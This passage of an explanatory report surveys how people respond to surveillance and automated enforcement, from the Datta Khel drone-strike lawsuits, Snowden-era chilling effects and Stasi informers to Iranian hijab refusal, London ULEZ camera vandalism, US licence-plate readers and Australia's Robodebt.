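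Relatives of the men killed at Datta Khel refused the compensation that the Pakistani authorities offered them. Refusing was expensive for families who had lost their main earner. But Pakistan's government had not fired the missiles, and its money came without an admission of responsibility from those who had. Accepting it might have looked like agreeing that the matter was closed. The families kept their grievance open by refusing, but they did not get an admission.

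Some Datta Khel families went to court instead. The Foundation for Fundamental Rights, which had found witnesses for the law schools, brought their case in the Peshawar High Court. The judges heard it even though FATA lay outside the ordinary courts' jurisdiction. In spring 2013 they ruled that the strikes were illegal and amounted to war crimes. They ordered the Pakistani government to stop them, by force if warnings failed, and to take the matter to the United Nations.

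The families had won almost everything a Pakistani court could give them. The court had recognised the dead as victims, after months in which officials had to answer questions about a programme they preferred not to discuss. But the judges had no power over the CIA, and the government did not shoot down any American drones. The strikes continued, and one killed Hakimullah Mehsud about six months after the ruling.

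The number of strikes fell to 26 in 2013 and 10 in 2015, but it had been falling since 2010, well before the ruling. Obama's new rules, the shrinking number of al-Qaeda leaders in the area and the approaching end of the combat mission in Afghanistan are more likely reasons for the decline than the ruling. The case is better evidence of what people wanted. Shah's interviewees who had lost relatives spoke of redress, and the families in this case spent about a year seeking it in court, whereas the theory of blowback predicts that they would take up arms.

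After American strikes in Pakistan ended, people in North Waziristan began to protest against a different kind of drone, the quadcopter. In May 2025 a quadcopter attack killed four children in a village near Mir Ali. Residents placed the bodies on a main road and refused to bury them until the authorities said who was responsible. At first they accused no one, because both the Pakistani army and the militants fly quadcopters in the district, and a small drone has no markings that villagers could read from the ground.

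Two days after the attack, the army denied responsibility and accused the Pakistani Taliban. The protesters had obtained a public answer, which the CIA never gave the families of Datta Khel, but had no way to check whether it was true.

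## Self-censorship and avoidance under non-lethal monitoring

People under armed drones could die if they guessed wrong about what drew an attack. Most people under surveillance risk something milder, such as a police visit, a lost job or a note in a file, and many risk nothing at all. Some still give up lawful speech or conduct because they fear being watched or punished. Lawyers and social scientists call this a chilling effect. The measured effects are often modest, and many people carry on as before. Those who withdraw most tend to have a particular reason to fear whoever is watching.

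### Measuring what people did not do

Chilling effects leave little evidence because they consist of things people avoid doing, such as making a search or attending a meeting. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) quotes the legal scholar Daniel Solove, who argues that nobody can be certain what a person would have said without surveillance, and that if courts simply take people's word for it, anyone can claim to have been chilled. American judges have been sceptical for this reason. In 1972 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to army surveillance of civilians because a "subjective 'chill'" was not a specific harm, and in 2013 it dismissed a similar case against the National Security Agency (NSA), calling the fears "too speculative".

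Researchers have tried several ways around the problem. They can compare what people did before and after learning about surveillance, though other changes at the same time may explain the difference. They can compare places with more and less surveillance, but a government may watch some places more closely because people there were already restless. They can run experiments that control who believes they are being watched, but most are short and carry no real penalty. Interviews are the best way to learn why people held back, but they depend on the kind of testimony that Solove warned about.

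### Reading and searching after the Snowden disclosures

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, which revealed that the agency was collecting internet data on a huge scale. Computers did most of the collecting and searching. Hardly any ordinary users faced a penalty, so a change in their behaviour would show the effect of merely knowing about the surveillance.

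Penney looked for a change in what people read on Wikipedia after the disclosures. He added up the monthly views, from January 2012 to August 2014, of 48 articles matching terrorism keywords on a US Department of Homeland Security list, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". Using interrupted time series analysis, he fitted one straight line to the months before the disclosures and another to the months after. A sudden effect appears as a gap between the two lines, and a lasting one as a change in slope.

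Views of the Wikipedia articles immediately dropped by more than 30 per cent. Excluding the article about Hamas, whose readership had soared during the Gaza wars of November 2012 and July 2014, the drop was just under 25 per cent. Views of English Wikipedia as a whole also fell by about 15 per cent that month, so only about 10 percentage points of the drop could be due to surveillance.

The evidence for a lasting effect is weaker. Total views went from rising by 41,421 a month to falling by 26,092 a month when the Hamas article was excluded, but the slope did not change significantly when it was included. The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), a review in Wikipedia's own newspaper, praises Penney's method but points out that he counted only desktop views, at a time when readers were moving to their phones. His figures for Wikipedia as a whole covered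 all platforms. A steady loss of desktop readers could therefore make interest in terrorism seem to fade while the rest of Wikipedia grew, though it would not easily explain a sudden drop in one month.

Penney also compared the 30 most sensitive terrorism articles with a group about security agencies, which should attract similar readers without worrying them. Views of the terrorism articles fell by 26 per cent and views of the agency articles by 19 per cent, though the second drop was not statistically significant. After he corrected for each month's views tending to resemble the previous month's, the drops were 25 and 7 per cent. The gap between the groups, the best estimate of the chilling effect, could therefore be from 7 to 18 points, depending on the method.

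The Hamas article had 1.2 million views in July 2014, a year after the disclosures, compared with an average of about 72,000 in months without a war. When people badly wanted to know about the group, a great many read the article despite any unease they felt about looking up an organization that the United States lists as terrorist.

Marthews and Tucker (2014), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, had already tracked Google searches for 282 terms in eleven countries and had people rate how sensitive each term was. According to Penney, they found that searches for sensitive terms fell by 5 per cent after June 2013. A later version of their paper, quoted by The Intercept (2016), describes the sensitive terms as ones that users "believed might get them in trouble with the U.S. government".

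Americans seem to have avoided only searches that might interest a terrorism investigator. Priceonomics reports that they did not cut back on personally embarrassing searches, such as "escorts", though users abroad did.

Even a 5 per cent drop was uncertain beforehand. In a note published as Wittes's *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance* (2014), Tucker acknowledged many reasons to expect no change, including that few people outside policy circles might care. Penney's result supports hers, using data from a different website. But both studies rely on June 2013, so anything else that discouraged people from reading about terrorism that month could have affected both.

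The drop in searches may also have been temporary. Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified* relays an observation that searches returned to their normal pace after a few months. People may have got used to the idea of surveillance, or noticed that nothing happened to those who searched freely. Someone who looks up "dirty bomb" and faces no consequences learns a little about the risk and can repeat the test every day at little risk, whereas a Waziri had to risk his life to find out whether jirgas were safe again.

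### People who mind but do not change

Surveys suggest that most people never changed their habits. Pew Research Center (2015) asked Americans whether they had changed their use of technology since the disclosures. Among those who had heard of the surveillance programmes, the share who said they had done so "a great deal" or "somewhat" was 18 per cent for email, 17 per cent for search engines and 15 per cent for social media. Of all adults, 22 per cent had changed at least one such habit.

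Concern made people more likely to change their behaviour, but most of those who were concerned did not. Pew Research Center found that 41 per cent of people who were at least somewhat concerned about the programmes had changed something. Some of the others may have thought they had nothing to hide, and some may have had no practical alternative to email.

These answers are compatible with the small fall in searches. The 17 per cent who changed how they used search engines come to about 15 per cent of all adults, once those who had not heard of the programmes are included. If each of them gave up a third of their sensitive searches, an invented figure, the total would fall by:

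0.15 × 1/3 = 0.05

The 5 per cent change that Marthews and Tucker found is an average, so it could come from a minority who changed their behaviour a good deal and a majority who didn't change it at all.

Muslim Americans had more reason than most to expect attention from counter-terrorism agencies, but even for them the evidence of self-censorship is mixed. Keller's *The Chilling Effect Is Real* cites a survey in which 77.2 per cent of Muslim respondents did not know any other Muslim who had changed their online behaviour. This is a poor measure, because people who stop visiting a website are unlikely to tell others. But the result still counts against the idea that surveillance had transformed the community's use of the internet.

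### Informers, trust and conformity in East Germany

*The impact of online surveillance on behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2017) notes that online surveillance is much easier to study empirically than offline surveillance was. East Germany is an exception, because its secret police, the Stasi, left records of how many informers worked in each county. The informers, who made up about 1 per cent of the population in the 1980s, were ordinary people who reported on colleagues, neighbours and friends, and none of their work was automated.

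The Stasi may have recruited more informers where people were already discontented, so a simple comparison of counties would be misleading. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) instead compares neighbouring counties on either side of a district border. East Germany's government in Berlin decided almost everything centrally, but each district's Stasi office set its own surveillance strategy, so these neighbours had much the same economic policy but different numbers of informers.

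The three economists compared such neighbours. They also predicted each county's density of informers from the density elsewhere in its district, so that the county's own troubles could not bias the result. They then examined residents' answers to a long-running household survey after German reunification in 1990.

People from counties with more informers trusted strangers less, took less interest in politics and were less likely to be self-employed. An increase of one standard deviation in the density of informers, which is more than a third of the average density, lowered trust by 0.1 of a standard deviation, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile of trust to about the 46th. The same increase lowered income by 84 euros a month and raised the share of time people spent unemployed by 1.4 percentage points. Trust fell before incomes did, which fits the economists' view that distrust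 did some of the economic damage. The study that Lichter and colleagues published in a journal in 2021 still reported persistently lower trust.

*Big Brother Watches You (Even When He's Dead)*, a later study by D'Acunto, Schnorpfeil and Weber (2022), qualifies these results. It used the same survey and a similar comparison across district borders, and found more conformity where surveillance had been heavier, but no significant effect on income or higher education and no link between surveillance and trust. For each standard deviation of extra surveillance, people were 3.7 percentage points less likely to hold far-left or far-right views, about a quarter less than average. They were also more likely to put money into fixed-interest savings, less likely to borrow, and more worried about immigration, although not more worried in general.

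The two teams' methods differ enough to explain some of the disagreement. D'Acunto and colleagues limited their main sample to heads of household and did not predict a county's informers from the rest of its district. Lichter and colleagues' estimates grew stronger when they added that step. A real effect can also fail to reach significance in a smaller sample. Still, the disagreement makes the figure of 84 euros less certain than it looks on its own.

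The conformity results also have a weakness. D'Acunto and colleagues tested many outcomes, from church attendance to vegetarianism, and interpreted most of the differences as obedience to old norms, but a preference for savings accounts is open to other explanations. Their more striking evidence is that nearly 30 years after the Berlin Wall fell, people from heavily watched counties were more likely to report that someone had denounced them to the Stasi.

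Neither study isolates the effect of being watched. The Stasi used what it learned to block people's careers and keep them out of university, and it could imprison them. East Germans also learned that friends had informed on them, so surveillance through informers may damage trust between people in a way that automated surveillance does not.

### Activists in Uganda and Zimbabwe

Interviews can capture what it was like to change behaviour under surveillance, which statistics cannot. For *The Chilling Effects of Surveillance and Human Rights*, Murray, Fussey and colleagues (2023) interviewed 44 opposition politicians, human rights defenders, journalists and other civil society figures, 32 in Uganda and 12 in Zimbabwe. All knew or strongly suspected that their government had watched them. The surveillance combined phone and internet monitoring with informers and physical tailing.

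Few of them had fallen silent altogether, but they spoke more carefully. One Ugandan criticised the authorities bluntly on television until station owners, afraid for themselves, asked for restraint. "Now I have to talk in parables," the interviewee said. A Zimbabwean artist turned down well-paid work that might have led to a clash with the authorities. Another Zimbabwean, who felt protected by being well known, said that about a third of the material in their tweets came from people who were afraid to post it themselves. Counting tweets would not have revealed this fear, because the criticism still appeared.

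Acquaintances also avoided the interviewees so as not to attract attention, and the interviewees in turn avoided others. One activist would leave friends at a bar without saying goodbye, feeling that somebody was always watching. The same person had stopped organising big demonstrations and now held small ones with trusted friends, because any newcomer might be an informer. Murray and colleagues argue that this particularly harms political opposition, since a movement that admits only trusted friends can't grow large.

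The interviews can't show how common these responses are. The researchers looked for people who had experienced surveillance, and chose those still trying to hold their governments to account. They would have missed anyone whom surveillance had frightened out of politics, so they may have understated complete withdrawal.

The penalties were also severe. Several interviewees mentioned prison or forced disappearance, so the risks they faced were closer to those in Waziristan than to those facing Wikipedia readers. Murray and colleagues think the patterns apply more widely. They cite research on British anti-fracking protests, where landowners who had let protesters camp on their land withdrew their support after the police contacted them. The effects surely differ in degree, though, when the worst outcome is an awkward conversation with a police officer.

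*'I started seeing shadows everywhere'* (Stevens, Fussey and Murray, 2023) describes a similar variety of effects in Zimbabwe, but it comes from the same research team, so it isn't independent confirmation. In June 2025 the Ugandan group Unwanted Witness published case studies from seven African countries, including these two, and reported that spyware and unchecked surveillance were stifling free expression. The group campaigns against such surveillance, and case studies can't establish a trend, but these suggest that the problem had persisted since the interviews.

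### Facial recognition and protest in China

In China, more of the surveillance is automated. Facial-recognition systems compare faces in camera footage with police records, and officers decide how to respond to a match. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) asked whether buying these systems reduces unrest. According to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China’s authoritarian regime stay in control*, they had records of 9,267 episodes of unrest from 2014 to 2020 and nearly 3 million government contracts.

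The economists first found that police bought more facial recognition software in the quarter after unrest. This makes its effect hard to measure, because places with more unrest also tend to have more of the software. Like some researchers who studied drone strikes, the economists therefore used the weather. Some weather conditions make people more likely to protest, particularly when there is unrest elsewhere in the country. If facial recognition suppresses protest, those conditions should lead to fewer protests where police have more of the software.

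An increase of one standard deviation in the stock of police facial recognition software cut the effect of favourable weather on protests by a quarter. Where police had bought both the software and high-resolution cameras, the effect was about half as large. To illustrate with invented numbers, if favourable weather normally brought eight extra protests, it would bring six where police had more of the software and four where they had more of both. Cameras alone made no difference. AI bought by other parts of local government also made no difference, which suggests that the result does not simply reflect richer or better-run places.

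Unlike the weather, purchases of facial recognition were a choice, so places that bought a lot of it may also have controlled protest in other ways. Beraja and colleagues tested several of these, including police hiring and the career incentives of local leaders, and found that none explained the result. They do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

The study also doesn't show whether people stayed at home out of fear. Facial recognition can have a chilling effect, deterring protesters who expect the police to identify them. But it can also help police find an organiser and detain her before the next march, which would reduce protest even if nobody else knew the software existed. People can see a camera but not the software behind it, so if visible surveillance were enough to frighten them, cameras alone should have had some effect, and they didn't. Residents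 may, however, have known or guessed which cameras could recognise them.

### Human and machine monitors

Experiments can separate the effect of a machine watcher from that of a human one by keeping everything else the same, but their results conflict. In *Humans judge, algorithms nudge* (2021), the organisational researchers Roshni Raveendhran and Nathanael Fast found that people were more willing to have their behaviour tracked by technology alone than by other people. They worried less that a machine would think badly of them.

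Rachel Schlund and Emily Zitek found the opposite in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy and increased resistance* (2024). In one of their experiments, people thought up ideas for a theme park while either a research assistant or a supposed AI monitored them and told them to try harder. Those who believed an AI was watching produced fewer ideas. More than 30 per cent of them criticised the surveillance, compared with about 7 per cent of those with a human monitor.

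The purpose of the monitoring may explain the difference. A fitness tracker gives its owner information without another person seeing how little he walks. A system that evaluates his work has power over him, and he can't explain himself to it as he could to a supervisor. Schlund and Zitek found that people objected less to the AI when they thought it was meant to help them develop rather than judge them. Both sets of experiments used low stakes, so they are weak evidence of how people would respond to a machine that could have them fined or deported.

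### Migrants who avoid clinics, schools and benefits

Some of the clearest evidence that people withdraw from ordinary services concerns deportation, one of the heaviest non-lethal penalties. From 2008 the US government introduced the Secure Communities programme. When local police fingerprinted someone they had arrested, a computer automatically checked the prints against immigration records, and officials decided whether to detain the person.

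In *Fear and the Safety Net*, first circulated in 2018, the economists Marcella Alsan and Crystal Yang studied the spread across the United States of Secure Communities, a programme that checked the fingerprints of people arrested by local police against immigration records. They found that Hispanic citizens became less likely to claim food stamps or sign up for health insurance under the Affordable Care Act. The programme posed no direct threat to them, since citizens can't be deported and applying for food stamps doesn't involve an arrest. The decline was steepest in households with both citizens and non-citizens, where citizens may have worried that an application would lead officials to a relative.

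Here, too, people avoided much more than the rule covered, but Alsan and Yang found little response in "sanctuary" cities, where local authorities limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement. This suggests that a credible promise not to pass on information can prevent much of the withdrawal.

Visible enforcement can change behaviour faster. In *Recent Immigration Raids Increased Student Absences* (2025), the education economist Thomas Dee found that raids in California's Central Valley early that year coincided with a 22 per cent rise in daily school absences, with the largest increase among the youngest children. Human officers carried out the raids, and parents could see or hear about them, so the finding concerns fear of arrest more than fear of data collection. It also covers a short period, and absences may have fallen again once the raids stopped.

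In June 2025, US health officials gave immigration authorities personal data on people enrolled in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. In August, a federal judge temporarily blocked the use of such data from the 20 states that had sued. Researchers can now test the effect of data sharing more directly by comparing enrolment in those states with enrolment elsewhere, much as Lichter and colleagues compared counties across a district border. Fewer families should have left Medicaid in the protected states if they respond to the actual risk, but the court order may have made little difference if they respond mainly to national news.

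### When monitoring reassures people

Many people approve of some forms of surveillance. In a 2019 Pew survey, 59 per cent of Americans thought it acceptable for police to use facial recognition to look for security threats in public places. In a survey of more than 2,000 internet users in China, published by the political scientist Genia Kostka in 2019, 80 per cent approved of social credit systems, which reward or punish people and firms for their conduct. Fear of giving the wrong answer could have raised the Chinese figure, but it is unlikely to explain the American one.

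People who feel safer under surveillance may have good reason. A review of 40 years of research, published in 2019 by the criminologist Eric Piza and colleagues, found that crime fell by about 13 per cent in places with security cameras compared with similar places without them, with the greatest effect in car parks. Someone who walks to her car at night may reasonably fear a mugger more than the police officer who might watch the footage. Monitoring reassures people when they think it is aimed at someone who threatens them, and some Waziris supported drones for this reason.

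People also tend to censor themselves and avoid places less when they know the rule and find it easy to follow. A driver who knows the speed limit can pass a camera without worrying about his relatives or his search history, and he can contest the fine if the camera makes a mistake. An immigrant family deciding whether to visit a clinic may not know who will see its address, and can't undo a deportation by complaining afterwards.

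Approval of a system can depend on how much people know about its uses. In an experiment published in 2022, Xu Xu, Kostka and Xun Cao told some Chinese university students that the authorities could use social credit for political repression, and support fell among those students. Telling others that the system helped to maintain social order did not raise support, probably because they had already heard this from state media. Some of the approval Kostka had measured earlier may therefore have come from people who had heard only about the benefits.

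People who approve of surveillance may still censor themselves. In an experiment published in 2016, the communication researcher Elizabeth Stoycheff reminded some participants that the government might be monitoring what they did online, then showed all of them an invented Facebook post about American air strikes against the Islamic State. The reminder made participants less willing to give their opinion if they considered such surveillance justified and believed they were in the minority. Polls that ask people whether monitoring bothers them might well miss this kind of self-censorship.

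## Evasion, refusal and sabotage of automated enforcement

Some people respond to being watched by quietly censoring themselves, while others break the rule in view of the camera or damage the camera. The cases in this section involve automated enforcement, or something close to it, in which a machine detects rule-breaking and a penalty follows with little or no human judgement.

People resist automated enforcement in four main ways. Hidden evasion means avoiding detection, for instance by driving only on roads without cameras. Open refusal means breaking the rule in plain sight or ignoring the fine. Sabotage means damaging the equipment, and institutional challenge means trying to end or change the system through courts, councils or elections.

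### Unveiled women in Iran

Iranian law requires women to cover their hair and wear loose clothes in public, and police patrols enforced it for decades. In September 2022 Mahsa Amini, a 22-year-old whom the morality police had detained over her headscarf, died in custody. Security forces killed more than 500 people while suppressing the protests that followed. The government then relied more on technology to enforce the dress code.

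The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2025) describes Nazer, a mobile app that police and vetted volunteers use to report unveiled women in cars. The user enters the number plate, place and time. The system flags the car to the police and immediately texts its owner, warning that they will impound it if the owner ignores the message. People still have to spot the offence and seize the car. In September 2024 an update extended the app to taxis, ambulances and public transport.

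In April 2024 the Iranian state flew drones over Tehran and the south of the country to look for unveiled women, and a Tehran university reportedly installed facial recognition at its gate.

Most women the courts sentenced in late 2024 received a fine, but some punishments were much harsher. The authorities gave Roshnak Alishah 14 lashes after she posted a video of herself, with her hair uncovered, confronting a man who had assaulted her. A new law would have allowed up to ten years in prison and fines of up to $12,000. It was due to take effect on 13 December 2024, but the Supreme National Security Council announced the law's suspension the next day.

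The president had still not signed the law when the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission* (2026) came out in March 2026. The older rules remained in force. Officials reported more than 97,500 public warnings over the New Year holiday in 2025, and women in three provinces were still receiving texts. In October 2025, an official in Tehran announced a force of 80,000 volunteers to monitor women's dress.

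Many Iranian women ignored these measures. Kaviani's *Where Did Iran's Hijab Police Go?* (June 2026) reports that patrols have largely vanished from the streets and uncovered hair is common. AP's *Iran hesitates to enforce headscarf rules amid war, economic pressures* (2026) describes women in crop tops at Tehran's pavement cafés. One woman in her thirties went bareheaded to a government office, where officials normally enforce the rule strictly.

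Nobody has a reliable figure for how many women go unveiled. Most of the descriptions come from Tehran, including one from a student in the city's affluent north who told AP that she felt overdressed with her arms and legs mostly covered. Kaviani calls the change uneven. The reports show that refusal is common and open in much of the capital, but not that most Iranian women have given up the headscarf.

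The authorities have put more pressure on businesses, closing at least 50 cafés, restaurants and other establishments between June and October 2025 for serving unveiled women. *Iranian women defy efforts by hardliners to enforce wearing of hijab* (Karimi and Lister, 2026) reports that at least seven more closed in Tehran on a single day in July 2026. The closures continued into November, when police in Baharestan County inspected 16 businesses, sealed three and sent closure notices to seven others (IranWire, *Police Shut Down Local Cafes in Baharestan {Iran} Over Mandated Hijab*, 2026).

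### How mass refusal overwhelms enforcement

A text message costs almost nothing, so a government can send as many as it likes. Impounding a car takes a tow truck, a space in a yard and an officer to deal with the owner. When detection is cheap and punishment is not, the risk to each person who refuses depends mainly on how many others do:

risk of a penalty = penalties the authority can carry out ÷ people refusing

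Suppose, with invented numbers, that a city's police can carry out 200 penalties a month. If 1,000 women go unveiled, each has a 1 in 5 chance of being penalized that month, but if 20,000 do, the chance falls to 1 in 100. Better cameras don't change these odds, because they find more offenders without giving police more tow trucks to impound cars.

Refusal can therefore grow by itself. A woman willing to accept a risk of 1 in 50 will keep her headscarf on until about 10,000 others have taken theirs off. When she joins them, she slightly lowers the risk for the next woman, who may be more cautious. The process is hard to start because the first to refuse face the greatest danger. In Iran, the 2022 protests moved many women past this stage at the same time, but many protesters were killed or imprisoned.

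One human rights organisation counted at least 618 arrests of women in 2024 under the police campaign to enforce Iran's dress code. The country has about 45 million women and girls. If only one in twenty went unveiled, an invented figure, there would have been one recorded arrest for every 3,600 unveiled women and girls. An unveiled woman's chance of arrest was therefore probably small, although the true number of arrests may be higher, and fines and impounded cars were more common.

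An authority in this position can still make penalties harsher, so that even a small risk of punishment frightens people, as the suspended law would have done. It can also punish someone with more to lose. A café owner may depend on one business for his whole income, and closing it affects hundreds of customers, so a few inspectors can enforce a rule that a whole police force could not enforce on customers individually.

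The policy scholar Mark Kleiman suggested another method, which is to concentrate enforcement on a few people and warn them in advance. Police who can punish only 200 people can name 200 and promise to punish any of them who offends. If all 200 obey, the police have used none of their capacity and can move on to the next 200. This works only if people believe the threat, and it is harder when those named become heroes.

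The state could also automate the penalty. If software took fines directly from women's bank accounts, fining 20,000 offenders would take hardly more work than fining 1,000, and mass defiance would protect each woman much less. Iran has closed at least one woman's account over the dress code, but only after a court case.

Limited capacity can't fully explain the retreat, since Iranian security forces killed thousands of people during nationwide protests in January 2026. The government's leaders seem to have decided that a fight over headscarves wasn't worth the risk during a war with the United States. Gholam Ali Haddad Adel, the supreme leader's father-in-law, said in September that wartime conditions prevented them from acting as they should. The head of the Basij militia told his commanders to handle the issue without harming internal cohesion.

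On this account, the number of women refusing still matters, because punishing thousands of them would anger many more people than punishing a few. But the state can reverse a political decision faster than it can fix a shortage of tow trucks. The Jerusalem Post's *Iranian judiciary cracks down on hijab compliance* reports that the head of the judiciary has complained of "nudity" in the streets, and hardliners want a clampdown. Women have won a large change in practice without a change in the law, and they could lose that gain when the war ends.

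### London's emission cameras

London's Ultra Low Emission Zone (ULEZ) charges drivers of older, more polluting vehicles £12.50 a day. Cameras read number plates, and if nobody pays the charge within three days, Transport for London (TfL) sends the vehicle's registered keeper a £180 penalty notice, which is halved if paid promptly. On 29 August 2023 the mayor, Sadiq Khan, extended the zone to the whole of London, which required about 2,750 more cameras.

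Opponents began attacking the cameras months before London's ULEZ expansion took effect. By August the police had reports of 185 damaged cables, 164 stolen cameras and 38 obscured ones, according to City AM's *ULEZ camera vandalism ‘will not stop’ London expansion*. Police counted at least 510 cameras stolen or vandalised between April and the end of August, according to the BBC's *Ulez*. By the end of October the total was 987, according to ITV News' *Nearly 1,000 Ulez cameras damaged or stolen in seven months* (2023). The rate therefore rose from about 100 a month to nearly 240 after the expansion.

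Campaigners' figures are much higher. *One in four new Ulez cameras already 'damaged or stolen'* (Heren, 2023) reports that a crowd-sourced map showed 450 of 1,762 new cameras out of action two days after the expansion. The map's organisers later counted 4,536 attacks in a little over a year. South West Londoner's *More than 4,500 ULEZ camera vandalisations since March 2023* multiplies this by £10,000 a camera to suggest a cost of up to £45 million. That must be too high, since cutting a cable doesn't destroy a camera. TfL says the cost was much lower but won't disclose it, arguing that a running total would encourage the vandals. The information regulator accepted this argument in its *Decision notice* (ICO, 2025).

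Drivers switched to cleaner vehicles despite the attacks. The Greater London Authority's *London-wide Ultra Low Emission Zone* (2025) reports that 91.6 per cent of vehicles seen in London met the standard in June 2023 and 96.7 per cent in September 2024. The number of non-compliant vehicles on an average day fell by nearly 100,000, or 58 per cent.

These figures come from the cameras, which can't count cars that avoid them. Campaigners used the map to plan routes around cameras, and some drivers tamper with their number plates. But random damage to cameras would leave the percentage unchanged, because the damaged cameras would miss clean and dirty vehicles alike. Evasion would have to account for most of those 100,000 vehicles to explain the fall, and there is no sign of it on that scale. Owners would have scrapped some old cars even without the charge, so the zone did not cause the whole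 change.

Sabotage failed partly because the cameras overlap. Suppose a quarter of them are broken and a driver passes four on the way to work. If the damage is random, the chance that all four are broken is:

0.25⁴ ≈ 0.004

That is about 1 in 250. The actual damage was concentrated in outer boroughs such as Bexley and Bromley, so a driver making short trips there had better odds. But he would have had to be lucky every day, and TfL kept replacing the cameras.

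Refusing to pay has not worked either, although it has made work for TfL. TfL (2025) attributes 94 per cent of outstanding ULEZ penalty debt to people with at least four unpaid penalties. One car had 88 court warrants against it. TfL sent its driver more than 130 letters, and enforcement agents visited 14 times before seizing the car, which sold for £7,000. The system would probably collapse if half of London's drivers refused to pay, but more than nine in ten vehicles already met the standard before the expansion, so most drivers never owed anything.

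Sabotage rarely led to arrest, but the punishment could be severe. Police had made five arrests by the end of October 2023, one for every 197 incidents. The Metropolitan Police's *Man jailed for 15 years over ULEZ camera explosion* (2026) reports that Kevin Rees, aged 63, was sentenced to 15 years in October 2026 for blowing up a camera with a home-made bomb. The judge found a "terrorism connection". Shrapnel went through a passing car, and a piece of metal hit the window frame of a child's bedroom more than 100 metres away, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Man convicted of causing explosion that blew up ULEZ camera*. Another man had cut the camera down earlier that day.

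Vandalism can also cause false penalties. In Chingford, somebody twisted two cameras to face roads outside London's Ultra Low Emission Zone (Ulez), and the system charged people who had never entered it. The BBC's *TfL to refund charges from vandalised Ulez cameras* reports that Transport for London (TfL) promised to cancel these penalties after dozens of residents complained to their London Assembly member.

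Conventional politics achieved a little more. Five councils challenged the expansion in the High Court and lost in July 2023. But a week earlier, the Conservatives had unexpectedly held a parliamentary seat in outer London after campaigning against the zone. In August Khan opened his scrappage scheme, which paid people to give up old vehicles, to all Londoners. The scheme eventually cost £210 million and removed more than 53,000 vehicles. The opposition had made it cheaper to comply, but the zone still covers the whole city.

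### Licence-plate readers in the United States

American police forces also use cameras that read number plates, many supplied by the company Flock Safety. Software compares each plate with lists of stolen cars and wanted people and alerts the police to a match. It also stores every sighting, so officers can later look up where a car has been. A match doesn't trigger an automatic fine, but an error can still lead to a frightening police stop. In 2020, police in Aurora, Colorado, held a mother and four girls at gunpoint after a plate reader matched their car's plate to a stolen motorcycle from another state. The city later paid them $1.9 million.

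Drivers can't easily avoid being recorded, since they must display a plate and the cameras record every passing car. Opponents have therefore focused on the cameras themselves. Volunteers have put tens of thousands of them on a public map called DeFlock. The map can help drivers avoid cameras, and it shows residents how many there are in their town, which many had not known. In early 2025 the camera company Flock demanded that the map's founder stop using the name, and he refused.

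Some people have destroyed cameras. Police in Suffolk, Virginia, charged a man with damaging 13 of them between April and October 2025. Vandals cut down several more that autumn in the neighbouring cities of Eugene and Springfield, Oregon. Attacks like these are a nuisance to a police department but barely affect the network, which is so large that one search in May 2025 covered more than 83,000 cameras.

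A Texas sheriff's office did far more damage to Flock when it used the company's cameras across the country to look for a woman who had had an abortion. The sheriff said her family feared for her safety. In the same month, 404 Media reported that local police were running searches on behalf of federal immigration officers. People who had accepted the cameras as a way to find stolen cars learned that police could also use the data to help deport their neighbours.

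City councils could act against the cameras because they were paying for them. Austin let its contract lapse in June 2025. Evanston, Illinois, ended its contract after state officials found that federal border agents had been able to search Illinois data, access that state law restricts. When the vendor, Flock, reinstalled cameras there without permission, the city covered them with plastic bags. Eugene, Oregon, cancelled its contract in December 2025. Vandals had cut down cameras there, but residents had also been campaigning at council meetings for months. By early 2026, about 30 cities and towns had cancelled contracts or switched cameras off.

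Flock says it works with more than 5,000 communities, so fewer than 1% had left. But the campaign led Flock to pause its pilot programmes with federal agencies in August 2025 and later to restrict some kinds of search.

Lawsuits have been slower than council votes, which can remove a town's cameras within weeks. Two residents of Norfolk, Virginia, sued over the city's more than 170 cameras, which had recorded one of the residents 526 times in about four and a half months. In January 2026 a federal judge ruled that the network did not yet track people closely enough to require a warrant, but left open whether a denser one would. The residents appealed, and a ruling in their favor could restrict cameras in several states.

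### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, was meant to recover overpaid welfare benefits, but its software wrongly flagged people who had little money. The software compared the income that people had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If the two did not match and the person could not explain why, it divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income for every fortnight.

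This produces false debts for anyone with irregular work. Take a man who earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses his job and correctly reports no income for the other half. His annual income is A$26,000, and the software calculates:

26,000 ÷ 26 = 1,000

It calculates that he had an undeclared income of A$1,000 in every fortnight when he claimed benefits, and bills him for some or all of those benefits. He can disprove this only with payslips, perhaps from an employer that closed years ago.

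Staff had checked about 20,000 such mismatches a year by hand. The automated system could send that many letters in a week. Many people paid because they assumed the government was right, and debt collectors pursued others. A royal commission later heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after being told they had debts.

People could appeal, and some won. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard these cases, ruled that averaged income could not prove a debt. The government did not challenge his ruling in court, where a defeat would have been public and binding. It dropped the debt in that case and kept using averages for everyone else.

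The scheme ended after legal aid lawyers took test cases to the Federal Court. In November 2019 the government conceded that the debt of one client, Deanna Amato, was unlawful, and stopped relying on averages the same month. A class action settled for about A$1.8 billion in refunds, cancelled debts and compensation, covering more than 400,000 people. In 2023 the royal commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

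### What resistance costs and what it changes

| Form | Cost to the resister | Effect on policy |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden evasion | Detours and constant attention; larger debts or prosecution if caught | None visible in London |
| Open refusal | In Iran, anything from a text to flogging or prison, with less risk to each woman as numbers grow | Patrols mostly gone, law unchanged |
| Sabotage | Usually nothing, but up to 15 years in prison | None clear in London or the US |
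| Institutional challenge | Time, legal fees and often years of waiting | Contracts cancelled in some US cities; Robodebt withdrawn and money repaid |

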